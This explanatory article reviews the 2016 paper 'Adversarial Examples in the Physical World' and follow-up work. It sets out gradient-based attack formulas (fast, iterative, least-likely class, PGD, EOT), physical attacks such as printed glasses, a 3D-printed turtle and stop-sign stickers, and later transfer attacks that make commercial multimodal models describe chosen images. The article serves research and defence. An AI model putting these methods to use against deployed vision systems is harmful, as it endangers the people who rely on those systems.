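# "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio: the experiment, its methods and the physical attacks that followed

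## What did the paper ask, and how did it make its adversarial images?

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed slightly altered images that fooled an image classifier, photographed the pages with a phone, and found that a large fraction of the images still fooled it. They had made no special effort to make the alterations survive printing or photography.

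An image classifier is a program that gives a whole picture one label, such as "washer" or "airplane". An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed to make such a program get it wrong. The change, called a perturbation, is often too slight for a person to notice. By 2016 researchers knew that random noise fools neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern classifiers, far less often than a carefully chosen perturbation does, even when the noise is much larger. They also knew that an adversarial example made for one model will often fool another. This tendency, called transfer, lets an attacker develop examples on their own model and then use them against one whose workings are secret.

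All of this work assumed that the attacker could give the model a file directly and so set every pixel value exactly. That assumption is reasonable for a spam filter or a malware detector, where the whole attack can take place inside a computer. But a robot, a surveillance system or a phone app gets its input from a camera or another sensor. The attacker controls only the object in front of the camera, and the ink, the lighting and the camera itself all alter the pixel values the model receives. A perturbation that shifts each value by a few units out of 255 might not survive these changes, and nobody had tested whether it would.

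Attacks through sensors already existed. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had produced sounds that phones recognised as voice commands but people heard as an unintelligible voice, and an intruder could defeat some face recognition systems by holding up a photograph of an authorised user. Neither attack relied on a very small change to an ordinary input. Dileep George had come closer to the paper's experiment. In less systematic trials, he noticed that images with no true class, built to make a network give them a particular label, could still get that label when seen through a camera.

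Kurakin and Bengio worked at Google Brain and Goodfellow at OpenAI. They posted the first version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 8 July 2016 and the fourth on 11 February 2017. They submitted it as a conference paper to the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but it appeared in the workshop track (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017).

### Loss, gradient and ε

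Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3, a neural network that classifies images, using pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network assigns each picture a probability for every class and labels it with the most probable one. The loss, J(X, y), measures how badly those probabilities fit an image X whose true label is y. It equals −log p(y|X), the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters until the loss is low across the training images.

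An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇J, is a list with one number for every pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up a little, so the attacker can make the network do worse by slightly raising values with positive entries and lowering those with negative ones. A standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the whole list in one pass.

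An attacker needs white-box access to run the attack, meaning knowledge of the network's architecture and parameters. Without it, the attacker must mount a black-box attack. Kurakin and colleagues assumed white-box access, mainly so that they could use a single Inception v3 network in all their experiments. They argued that their results would extend to attackers without such access, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

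The attacker also has a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, and the attacker may change all of them by up to ε. By contrast, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition with printed glasses in the same year, changed only the pixels of the frames, but by large amounts.

### The three attacks

The simplest attack, the fast method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where it has the longer name "fast gradient sign method". With X′ for the adversarial image, the formula is

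X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative (or 0 in the rare case that it is exactly zero). Every pixel value therefore moves once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

This method treats the network as roughly linear over short distances. In a linear function, the effects of separate changes add up. If raising pixel value i by one unit raises the loss by gᵢ, then changing every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises it by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. An image has so many pixel values that this sum can be large even if every term is small. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear account. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence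 of 97.6%.

Real networks are only approximately linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poorer guide as the image moves away from it. The basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced, deals with this by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh before each one:

X′₀ = X

X′ₙ₊₁ = Clip( X′ₙ + α · sign(∇J(X′ₙ, y)) )

Here α is the step size. After each step, if a pixel value is more than ε from its value in the original image, or outside the range 0 to 255, the Clip function moves it to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255.

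The authors set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which makes 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. This heuristic rule gives the image enough steps to reach the edge of its permitted range and keeps the amount of computation manageable.

With ε = 8, the fast method computes the gradient once and changes a pixel value of 120 to either 112 or 128. The basic iterative method takes ten steps of 1, and the direction can change as the rest of the image changes. If seven steps go up and three go down, the value finishes at 124. If all ten go up, it reaches 128 after the eighth step and Clip keeps it there for the last two. The iterative image can therefore have a finer pattern than the fast one, in which almost every value is at one extreme or the other.

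Both of these methods push the network away from the right answer without targeting a particular wrong one. That is enough on a dataset with ten clearly distinct classes. But ImageNet has many classes that closely resemble each other, including several breeds of sled dog, and making the network confuse one breed with another achieves little. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio wanted "more interesting mistakes", such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

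Their least-likely class method therefore picks a target: the class z to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image. In a well-trained classifier this class usually has nothing in common with the true one. The method then walks towards it, with the same step size and number of steps as before:

X′ₙ₊₁ = Clip( X′ₙ − α · sign(∇J(X′ₙ, z)) )

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss computed with z as the correct label, which is the same as raising the probability of z.

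### Results on digital images

None of the three methods guarantees an error, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured how often each one worked before they printed any images. They ran each method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε between 2 and 128, and recorded top-1 accuracy (how often the true label is the network's first guess) and top-5 accuracy (how often it is among the first five).

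The fast method cut top-1 accuracy by half, and top-5 accuracy by about 40%, even at the smallest ε. Accuracy then barely changed up to ε = 32. Beyond that, it fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, because the method adds noise in proportion to ε and by then the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too. The basic iterative method produced better adversarial images than the fast method below ε = 48 and stopped improving above it. The least-likely class method made the classifier mislabel most images even when ε was small.

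*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a companion paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), gives exact figures for small ε. They ran the attacks on an Inception v3 network they had trained themselves. The fast method left its top-1 accuracy at roughly 31% to 37% for every ε from 2 to 32. The results for the two iterative methods follow.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
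|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, top-1 | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative, top-5 | 94.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| Least-likely class, top-1 | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Least-likely class, top-5 | 94.1 | 49.3 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

When the attacker knows the network completely, pushing an image toward a class far from the correct one does much more harm than just pushing it away from the correct class. The exception is at ε = 2, where the basic iterative method does slightly more harm on the top-5 measure.

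Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in the rest of their experiments, including those with printed pages. A change of 16 is about 6% of the full range of a pixel value, and people see it as faint noise, if at all. The attacks caused plenty of errors within that limit, so larger changes, which a viewer would notice, were unnecessary.

### What became of the iterative attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* appeared later in 2016 and dealt mainly with defence. In adversarial training, a developer mixes freshly made adversarial examples into the training data so that the network learns to label them correctly. Researchers had tried this only on small datasets. Kurakin and colleagues did it on ImageNet, replacing half of the 32 images in each training batch with adversarial versions made by a single step towards the least likely class. They drew a new ε at random for each image,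 because a network trained on one fixed ε became robust only to that value.

Adversarial training worked against single-step attacks. At ε = 16, it raised top-1 accuracy on adversarial images from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 percentage points. It barely helped against iterative attacks. The trained network scored 1.5% under the least-likely class method at ε = 16, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Training on iterative examples instead took a great deal of computing and brought no observed benefit.

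They also found that testing such defences with the fast method can be misleading. A network they had trained on the method's images scored 87.0% on new ones at ε = 16, but only 76.6% on clean photographs. The fast method uses the true label to compute the perturbation in a single, predictable step, so the network had learned to identify the label from the perturbation. They called this "label leaking" and advised against using the fast method with true labels to test a defence.

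The same paper compared how well the attacks transfer between networks. The authors made adversarial examples from 1,000 images on each of four related networks, kept those that fooled the network they came from, and tried them on the other three. At ε = 16, the fast method's examples fooled the other networks 47% to 59% of the time, the basic iterative method's 30% to 46%, and the least-likely class method's 9% to 15%. The least-likely class method transferred worst even though it did the most damage to a known network. The authors suggested, without testing the idea, that iterative methods fit the perturbation too closely to one network's parameters.

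A year later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the iterative attack the mathematical setting in which most researchers now know it. They wrote robust training as a contest between two optimisation problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation δ that makes the loss L as high as possible. In the outer part, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the data. The fast method tries to solve the inner problem in one step, and the basic iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimising under a constraint. "Projected" means that the algorithm returns to the nearest permitted point after each step. Clip does this when the constraint is a limit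 on each pixel.

In their experiments, Mądry and colleagues started the search at random points within the permitted range, whereas the 2016 method starts at the original image. For a handful of images, they repeated the search from 100,000 such points, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse perturbations than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand those attacks. Training against PGD succeeded where the ImageNet attempt had failed, though on much smaller images. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept an accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

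Adversarial training has again proved difficult with multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that adversarial training of an ordinary multimodal model made it worse on both clean and adversarial images. The training helped only when they started with an image-processing component that had already undergone very large-scale adversarial training.

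The 2016 method remains in use with few changes. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applies it to multimodal models under its original name and without a random start, with ε from 1 to 8 and up to 500 steps. The plain version still transfers poorly to other models. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) ran 50 steps of PGD on a few small open models to make their output incoherent. With a limit equivalent to an ε of about 2.5, the attack disturbed the open models, but commercial ones still described the picture accurately. GPT-5.1 and several other commercial models described scenes that were not there only after the limit was removed and the picture turned into visible noise.

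Other researchers have since largely overcome that weakness at ε = 16, the limit Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio set. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make a commercial model describe a different picture of their choosing. They used a variant of the iterative attack with momentum, in which each step follows a running combination of past gradients. They ran 300 steps against eight open image encoders at once to keep the perturbation from fitting any one too closely. They also sent the commercial model 121 queries per image to find which regions mattered most to its answers. The attack succeeded on 97% of 100 image pairs with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without these queries, it still succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64%. An older attack that relied on one open model at a time succeeded on at most 4% in the same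 test.

Success required only moderate similarity between the model's description and the target picture's, a fairly low standard. Under a stricter standard that required the description to contain or imply all three of the target's keywords, the success rates with queries were 22%, 17% and 13%.

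## How many of the images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed?

Inception v3 misclassified about two thirds of the images made with the fast method at ε = 16 after they were printed and photographed with a phone. It also misclassified about a fifth of the unaltered images on the same pages. The two iterative attacks had been more effective on digital images, but they lost much more of their effect after printing and photographing than the fast method did.

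### From file to photograph

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used the term "photo transformation" for the process of printing an image, photographing the page and cropping the image out of the photo. They saved every clean and adversarial image as a PNG file, which preserves pixel values exactly. They laid out several pairs of clean and adversarial images on each page, with QR codes in the corners, and printed the pages on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer at 600 dots per inch.

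They photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, roughly straight on and in ordinary indoor light. They deliberately did not control the exact lighting, distance or angle.

A program then located the four QR codes in each photo, used their positions to correct the perspective, and cut out each image at its original size. If the program missed any code, the researchers discarded the whole photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images. Finally, they ran the network on both the cropped photos and the original files.

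Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed and photographed images from all three attacks at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, using two samples of 102 images for each attack and ε. They drew the first sample at random, to estimate how often an attack succeeds when the attacker cannot choose which picture to alter. For the second, "prefiltered" sample, they kept an image only if the network labelled the clean file correctly and the adversarial file wrongly, with the true label missing from its top five predictions. The network's top prediction also had to have a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker with white-box access can filter images this way by running the network on each file before printing.

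### The destruction rate

To measure how many attacks a transformation undoes, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

d = Σₖ C(Xₖ) · (1 − C(X′ₖ)) · C(T(X′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(Xₖ) · (1 − C(X′ₖ))

Xₖ is a clean image, X′ₖ is its adversarial version and T is the transformation. C equals 1 if the network labels an image correctly and 0 if it does not. The denominator counts the successful attacks, in which the network labels the clean image correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly. The numerator counts how many of those adversarial images the network labels correctly after the transformation. If 80 attacks succeed as files and the network labels 20 of those images correctly in photographs, the destruction rate is 25%.

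Every adversarial image in the prefiltered sample fooled the network before it was printed, so the denominator is the number of images. The numerator is the number of adversarial photos that the network labels correctly. The destruction rate therefore equals the accuracy on adversarial photos, and both are 5.1% for the fast method at ε = 16. In the random sample, the same attack has a destruction rate of 12.5% but an accuracy of 36.4%, because the accuracy also counts images on which the attack had never worked.

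### Results on photographs

The following figures are all top-1 accuracies, so a lower number on adversarial images means a more successful attack.

| Attack | ε | Random sample: adversarial files | Random sample: clean photos | Random sample: adversarial photos | Prefiltered: clean photos | Prefiltered: adversarial photos (= destruction rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 81.8% | 5.1% |
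| Fast | 8 | 30.4% | 70.6% | 49.0% | 77.1% | 14.6% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 26.5% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 89.2% | 64.7% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class | 8 | 0.0% | 76.5% | 69.6% | 96.0% | 88.9% |

In the random sample, printing and photographing the images made almost no difference to the fast method at ε = 16. The network's accuracy was 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photos. The least-likely class method was by far the strongest attack on files, cutting accuracy to 1.0%. On photos, accuracy rose to 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for clean photos.

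The same reversal is sharper in the prefiltered sample. At ε = 16, the network correctly labelled 5.1% of the photos of fast-method images, compared with 87.5% of the photos of images made with the least-likely class method.

Even the fast method looks weaker by the top-5 measure. At ε = 16, the true label was among the network's first five guesses for none of the prefiltered files, but for 39.4% of the photos of them. In the random sample, top-5 accuracy was 67.7% on adversarial photos and 91.9% on clean ones.

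### Why the strongest digital attacks survived worst

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods rely on subtler perturbations, with changes to many pixels finely adjusted to one another. Printing and photographing disturb these adjustments, but the fast method's cruder changes keep more of their effect.

Printing and photographing a picture changes its pixels substantially. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, printed 30 ImageNet pictures and photographed them from the front. The mean squared difference between the photos and the original files was about 1,789. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical change of about 42 in each pixel value, more than twice the largest perturbation in the 2016 experiment. When the process was repeated on the photos, the third and fourth rounds removed less additional detail.

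A large change to an image does not necessarily undo an attack. Kurakin and colleagues tested which kinds of change do by digitally altering adversarial versions of 1,000 randomly chosen validation images. At ε = 16, changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% to 90% for the iterative methods, but none of the changes destroyed every adversarial example.

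Brightening an image does less damage than blurring it, partly because it adds the same amount to every pixel value, which leaves the perturbation intact unless values hit the limit of 255. Blurring replaces each value with an average of its neighbours. If an attack raises one pixel by 16 and lowers the next by 16, the two changes cancel out, but if it raises both, the average is still 16 higher. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, because people barely notice its loss.

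In the printed experiment, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio drew a new sample for each attack and each ε, so differences between the samples could have contributed to differences between the attacks. They used the same 1,000 images throughout the artificial tests, and the attacks still ranked in the same order, with the fast method's examples surviving best and the least-likely class method's surviving worst.

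The fast method also tends to make larger changes than the iterative methods do at the same ε. This difference in size, rather than fine adjustments, might explain some of its advantage, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Even at ε = 4, the fast method had a prefiltered destruction rate of 32.4%, far below the 87.5% for the least-likely class method at ε = 16.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were surprised that the iterative attacks did worse on prefiltered images than on random ones. The destruction rate for the least-likely class method at ε = 16 was 72.2% in the random sample and 87.5% in the prefiltered one. They took this as a sign that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through changes too subtle to survive being photographed. But the filter also changed the mix of clean images. The network labelled 95.8% of the clean prefiltered photos correctly, compared with 71.1% of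 the random ones, so the prefiltered sample may have contained pictures whose true labels were easier to recover.

Later evidence on the reversal is mixed. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used the destruction rate to measure how many of 5,000 ImageNet images a defence recovered. Iterative attacks fooled the network more often than single-step ones but were easier to undo, and two existing defences recovered about 90% of the images. However, these iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, were different from those in the printing experiment. They look for the smallest perturbation that works, so a small disturbance can undo them.

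In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), Xu, Szyller and colleagues repeated the printing procedure and did not find the reversal. They used six images, a 600-dpi colour laser printer, a handheld iPhone 13 Pro and ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. At ε = 8, the network mislabelled all six digital files under both the fast method and a 12-step iterative attack. After printing, it labelled three images correctly for each method at ε = 8 and two at ε = 16. Six images are too few to overturn the earlier result, and Xu and colleagues did not test the least-likely class method, which had survived printing least well.

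### The phone-app demonstration

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran a black-box test on the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that classifies camera images using a differently trained network. They printed an original picture of a washing machine and adversarial versions with ε = 4 and ε = 8. The app labelled the clean print "washer" and gave the adversarial prints other labels. The researchers also showed the effect live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking competition.

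The demonstration showed that a printed example can transfer to another network, but not how often this happens, because Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested the app on only "several" images and reported no success rate.

### What the numbers can support

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that an attacker using the fast method at ε = 16 could expect the network to mislabel about two thirds of the photos. In the random sample, it mislabeled 63.6%. But it also mislabeled 20.2% of the clean photos, either because it already misclassified the original file or because photographing the image caused the error. The perturbation therefore added about 43 percentage points of error. For the least-likely class method at ε = 16, it added only 11 points.

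The destruction rate counts an attack as having survived whenever the adversarial photo gets a wrong label, even if the clean photo of the same picture does too. In the prefiltered sample for the fast method at ε = 16, the network had labelled every clean file correctly but got 18.2% of the clean photos wrong. In some of the 94.9% of attacks counted as surviving, the network might therefore have mislabelled the photo even without the perturbation.

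With about 100 images in each sample, chance can also shift the results considerably. The 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 36.4% is a little under 10 percentage points either way. Even on photos of clean images, accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 79.8% across the twelve random samples.

The fast method's 43-point effect at ε = 16 is far too large to be due to chance. The least-likely class method's 11-point effect is less certain, since the margin of error is about 14 points if the clean and adversarial photos are treated as independent samples. Comparing each adversarial photo with the clean photo of the same picture would be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. At ε = 4, the least-likely class method lowered accuracy on photos from 76.8% to 75.8%, a difference of about one image.

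Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed printed clean and adversarial images, but they also needed a control: printed images with random changes of the same size. Random noise has little effect on how the classifier labels digital images, and probably has little effect on printed ones too. But without that control, we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the fast method's effect came from the chosen direction of the changes and how much from adding any strong pattern before printing and photographing.

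The paper also does not report whether the photographs kept the same wrong label that the files had received. *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”* (2016), a blog post, raised this point soon after the paper appeared. The omission matters most for the least-likely class method, in which the attacker chooses a particular wrong label, because the tables count any wrong label as a success. Jan and colleagues also described the 2016 evaluation as a test of untargeted attacks, which are easier than targeted ones.

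In *Physical Adversarial Examples*, an undated set of slides for a talk, Kurakin and Goodfellow said that up to 87% of images could remain misclassified, which matches the fast method's destruction rate of 12.5% in the random sample. On a slide that began "Don't panic!", they explained that the 87% applied to only one method, that many of the errors merely confused one breed of dog with another, and that making a model predict a specific class was "REALLY hard".

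### A lower bound, and what the authors expected next

The iterative attacks had only modest success, but Kurakin and colleagues described their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because they had made no allowance for the printer or the camera.

Xu and colleagues' experiment supports this. Besides the ordinary attacks, they ran versions that, at each step, printed the current images, photographed them with a phone and computed the loss from the photographs. They could not calculate a gradient through the printer, so they treated the printer and camera as if both passed every change through unaltered. This approximation is good enough because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photo, and the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

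With this change, the 12-step attack left none of the six printed images correctly labelled at ε = 4, 8 or 16. The ordinary version had left three correct at ε = 4. The new attack's digital files were less effective than before, and three of the six were still correctly labelled, because the attack optimised the images for paper. Xu and colleagues used the same printer and phone to make and test the images, so these results do not show how well such an attack would work with other equipment.

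In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues expected that later attacks would succeed more often by explicitly modelling the physical process. Jan and colleagues did this without printing every attempt. They trained a neural network on 200 pairs of image files and photographs to predict how a picture would look once printed and photographed, then built the attack on the predicted photo. They combined this with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that optimises an attack over many simulated viewing conditions. In tests involving more than 3,000 photographs, their method outperformed three others, including EOT alone.

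Kurakin and colleagues also expected attacks using physical objects other than printed pictures, and attacks on other kinds of machine learning system, such as reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act by trial and error. They predicted physical attacks without access to the model's parameters or architecture, presumably by transfer. Digital attacks of this kind already existed. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on the answers of image recognition services from Amazon, Google and MetaMind. Adversarial images of handwritten digits made for the substitute then fooled each service more than 80% of the time.

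Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio hoped that others would develop defences. Of the attacks they tested, the fast method survived printing best, and it was also the one adversarial training defended against best in their companion paper. Kurakin and Goodfellow suggested such training in their slides as a possible defence, but the companion paper had tested it only on digital files.

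## Do physical attacks survive changes of distance, angle and shape?

An adversarial example made for one fixed view often stops working when the camera moves. One made for many views can keep working despite large changes in distance and angle, but it usually requires alterations that people can see. Researchers worked this out between 2016 and 2018, mostly through a debate about stop signs.

### Glasses made to survive printing

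Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did nothing to help their images survive being printed and photographed. In the same year, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues planned for both steps in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They wanted a person wearing printed glasses frames to fool a face recognition network, either by passing for someone else or by going unrecognised.

They first tried near-invisible changes to the whole face, averaging 1.7 units per pixel, which always worked on digital files. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 units per pixel, so changes this small were unlikely to work when printed. They therefore altered only the eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and let their colours change by any amount.

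They also searched for a single pattern that worked across a set of photos of the wearer. They moved and rotated the frames slightly at each step because glasses shift on a face. The search penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly, and colours that the printer could not reproduce.

Three of the authors wore the frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair to print. They avoided recognition by two networks in 80% to 100% of photos, although one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. Impersonation was less reliable. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photos, while another passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and changed their pose only slightly.

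Sharif and colleagues submitted their paper to a conference before the first version of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* appeared, but their paper came out after it. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that most of their own experiments used an attack that needed much less computation than the one Sharif and colleagues used.

### The objection from moving cars

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that both groups had taken photos from a short distance. A self-driving car films a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, and only has to recognise the sign in most of the video frames. As the camera moves back, the sign covers fewer pixels, so each pixel averages over a larger area of the sign and fine patterns disappear.

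They tested this on YOLO, a detector (a program that finds and labels objects in a larger scene). They made adversarial stop signs for YOLO and for a separate traffic-sign classifier, using the fast method, the iterative method and L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack. To give the attacks a good chance of working, they set ε at 51 for the fast method, over three times the largest value in the printed-photo experiment. They printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on all the photos. A4 paper is much smaller than a real stop sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road.

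| Attack | Model it was made for | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | YOLO | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | YOLO | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | YOLO | 51% | 93% |
| Fast | Classifier | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative | Classifier | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | Classifier | 90% | 100% |

Most of the attacks lost most of their effect at 1.5 m. The signs made with the fast method for the classifier were the exception and worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues thought this was because their patterns were coarser. They concluded that a perturbation works best at one distance.

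Against YOLO at 0.5 m, the iterative attack survived much better than the fast one, the opposite of the 2016 result. The step size may explain the difference. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 at each step, and Lu and colleagues by 10. The larger steps may have produced images that relied less on the fine adjustments that printing destroys.

YOLO also detected only 65% of the clean signs at 0.5 m and 28% at 1.5 m. The published destruction rates are consistent with counting only the clean signs that YOLO detected at each distance. That would leave 65 signs at 0.5 m and 28 at 1.5 m for the attacks on YOLO, and 20 and 9 for the attacks on the classifier, so the surprising 22% is probably two signs out of nine.

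Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one adversarial sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it as a stop sign in the rest. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would ignore such an error. However, the researchers acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because they had tried to change all of the detector's output, including parts unrelated to stop signs.

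They asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, such examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Expectation over transformation

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) and showed that physical attacks can survive changes of distance and angle.

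An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′, close to the original x, that makes the probability of a target label y as high as possible. But a classifier looking through a camera never receives x′ itself. It receives t(x′), where t is a transformation that stands for everything in between, such as a rotation, a change of distance or different lighting. In EOT, the attacker chooses a range of transformations T and optimises the average result over all of them:

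max over x′ of E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

E is the average over these random draws. The first term is higher when the classifier gives the target label a higher probability. The second term penalises visible changes, where d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

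The attacker cannot average over every possible view, so the algorithm estimates the average. At each step, it applies a few random transformations to the current image, computes the gradient through each one, and changes the image in the direction that helps the attack most on average. Each step uses new random transformations, so the image cannot overfit to a few views.

An attack that has to work across a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation. Suppose brightening one patch raises the target's log-probability by 3 when the camera is on the left, but lowers it by 2 when the camera is on the right. The average gain across the two positions is 0.5, whereas an attacker who knew the camera would be on the left could gain 3 from the same change. The EOT researchers found that an image needed a smaller perturbation to withstand rotations of up to 30° than to withstand rotation,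 movement and rescaling together.

For a three-dimensional object, x is the texture, the pattern of colours on its surface, and t produces a picture of the object in a particular pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so

t(x) = Mx + b

The matrix M records which parts of the texture appear where in the picture, and b supplies the background. This makes the gradient easy to compute, but the algorithm has to recompute M and b for every new pose. To save time, the researchers used 40 poses at each step and replaced as few as eight of them for the next.

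They tested the method on Inception v3, the network from the 2016 experiment. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they chose a target label at random, made an adversarial version and applied 1,000 random transformations to it. On average, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%.

They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, also allowing for changes in lighting and errors in the printed colours, and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos, gave it another wrong label in 16 and the correct one in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and the correct one in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In their slides, Kurakin and Goodfellow had described targeted attacks like these as very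 hard.

The turtle experiment addressed the objection about angle better than the one about distance. The simulation included every possible rotation, but the longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance in their test.

### Stickers on a real stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested a much wider range of distances. They also optimised over many views, but they added real photos of stop signs from different distances and angles to the simulated changes, because a simulation might miss some physical effects. Like Sharif and colleagues, they penalised colours that were hard to print.

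They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few places. This showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then recalculated the perturbation for those areas only and printed it as black-and-white stickers that looked like street art or graffiti.

In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and also recognised a clean sign from the same position. The destruction rate includes no such check on the clean photo.

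Their best stickers made a US road-sign classifier classify the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photos. The margin was narrow in some photos, such as the one taken at 5 feet and 15°, where the speed limit got a probability of 0.39 and the stop sign 0.30. The attack also succeeded in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Against a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the laboratory photos and 87.5% of the frames.

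However, the researchers had cropped each image around the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

Cropping was central to the reply by Lu, Sibai and colleagues, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another widely used detector, on the photos and videos of the altered signs, including an earlier set of stickers and posters from the same project. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

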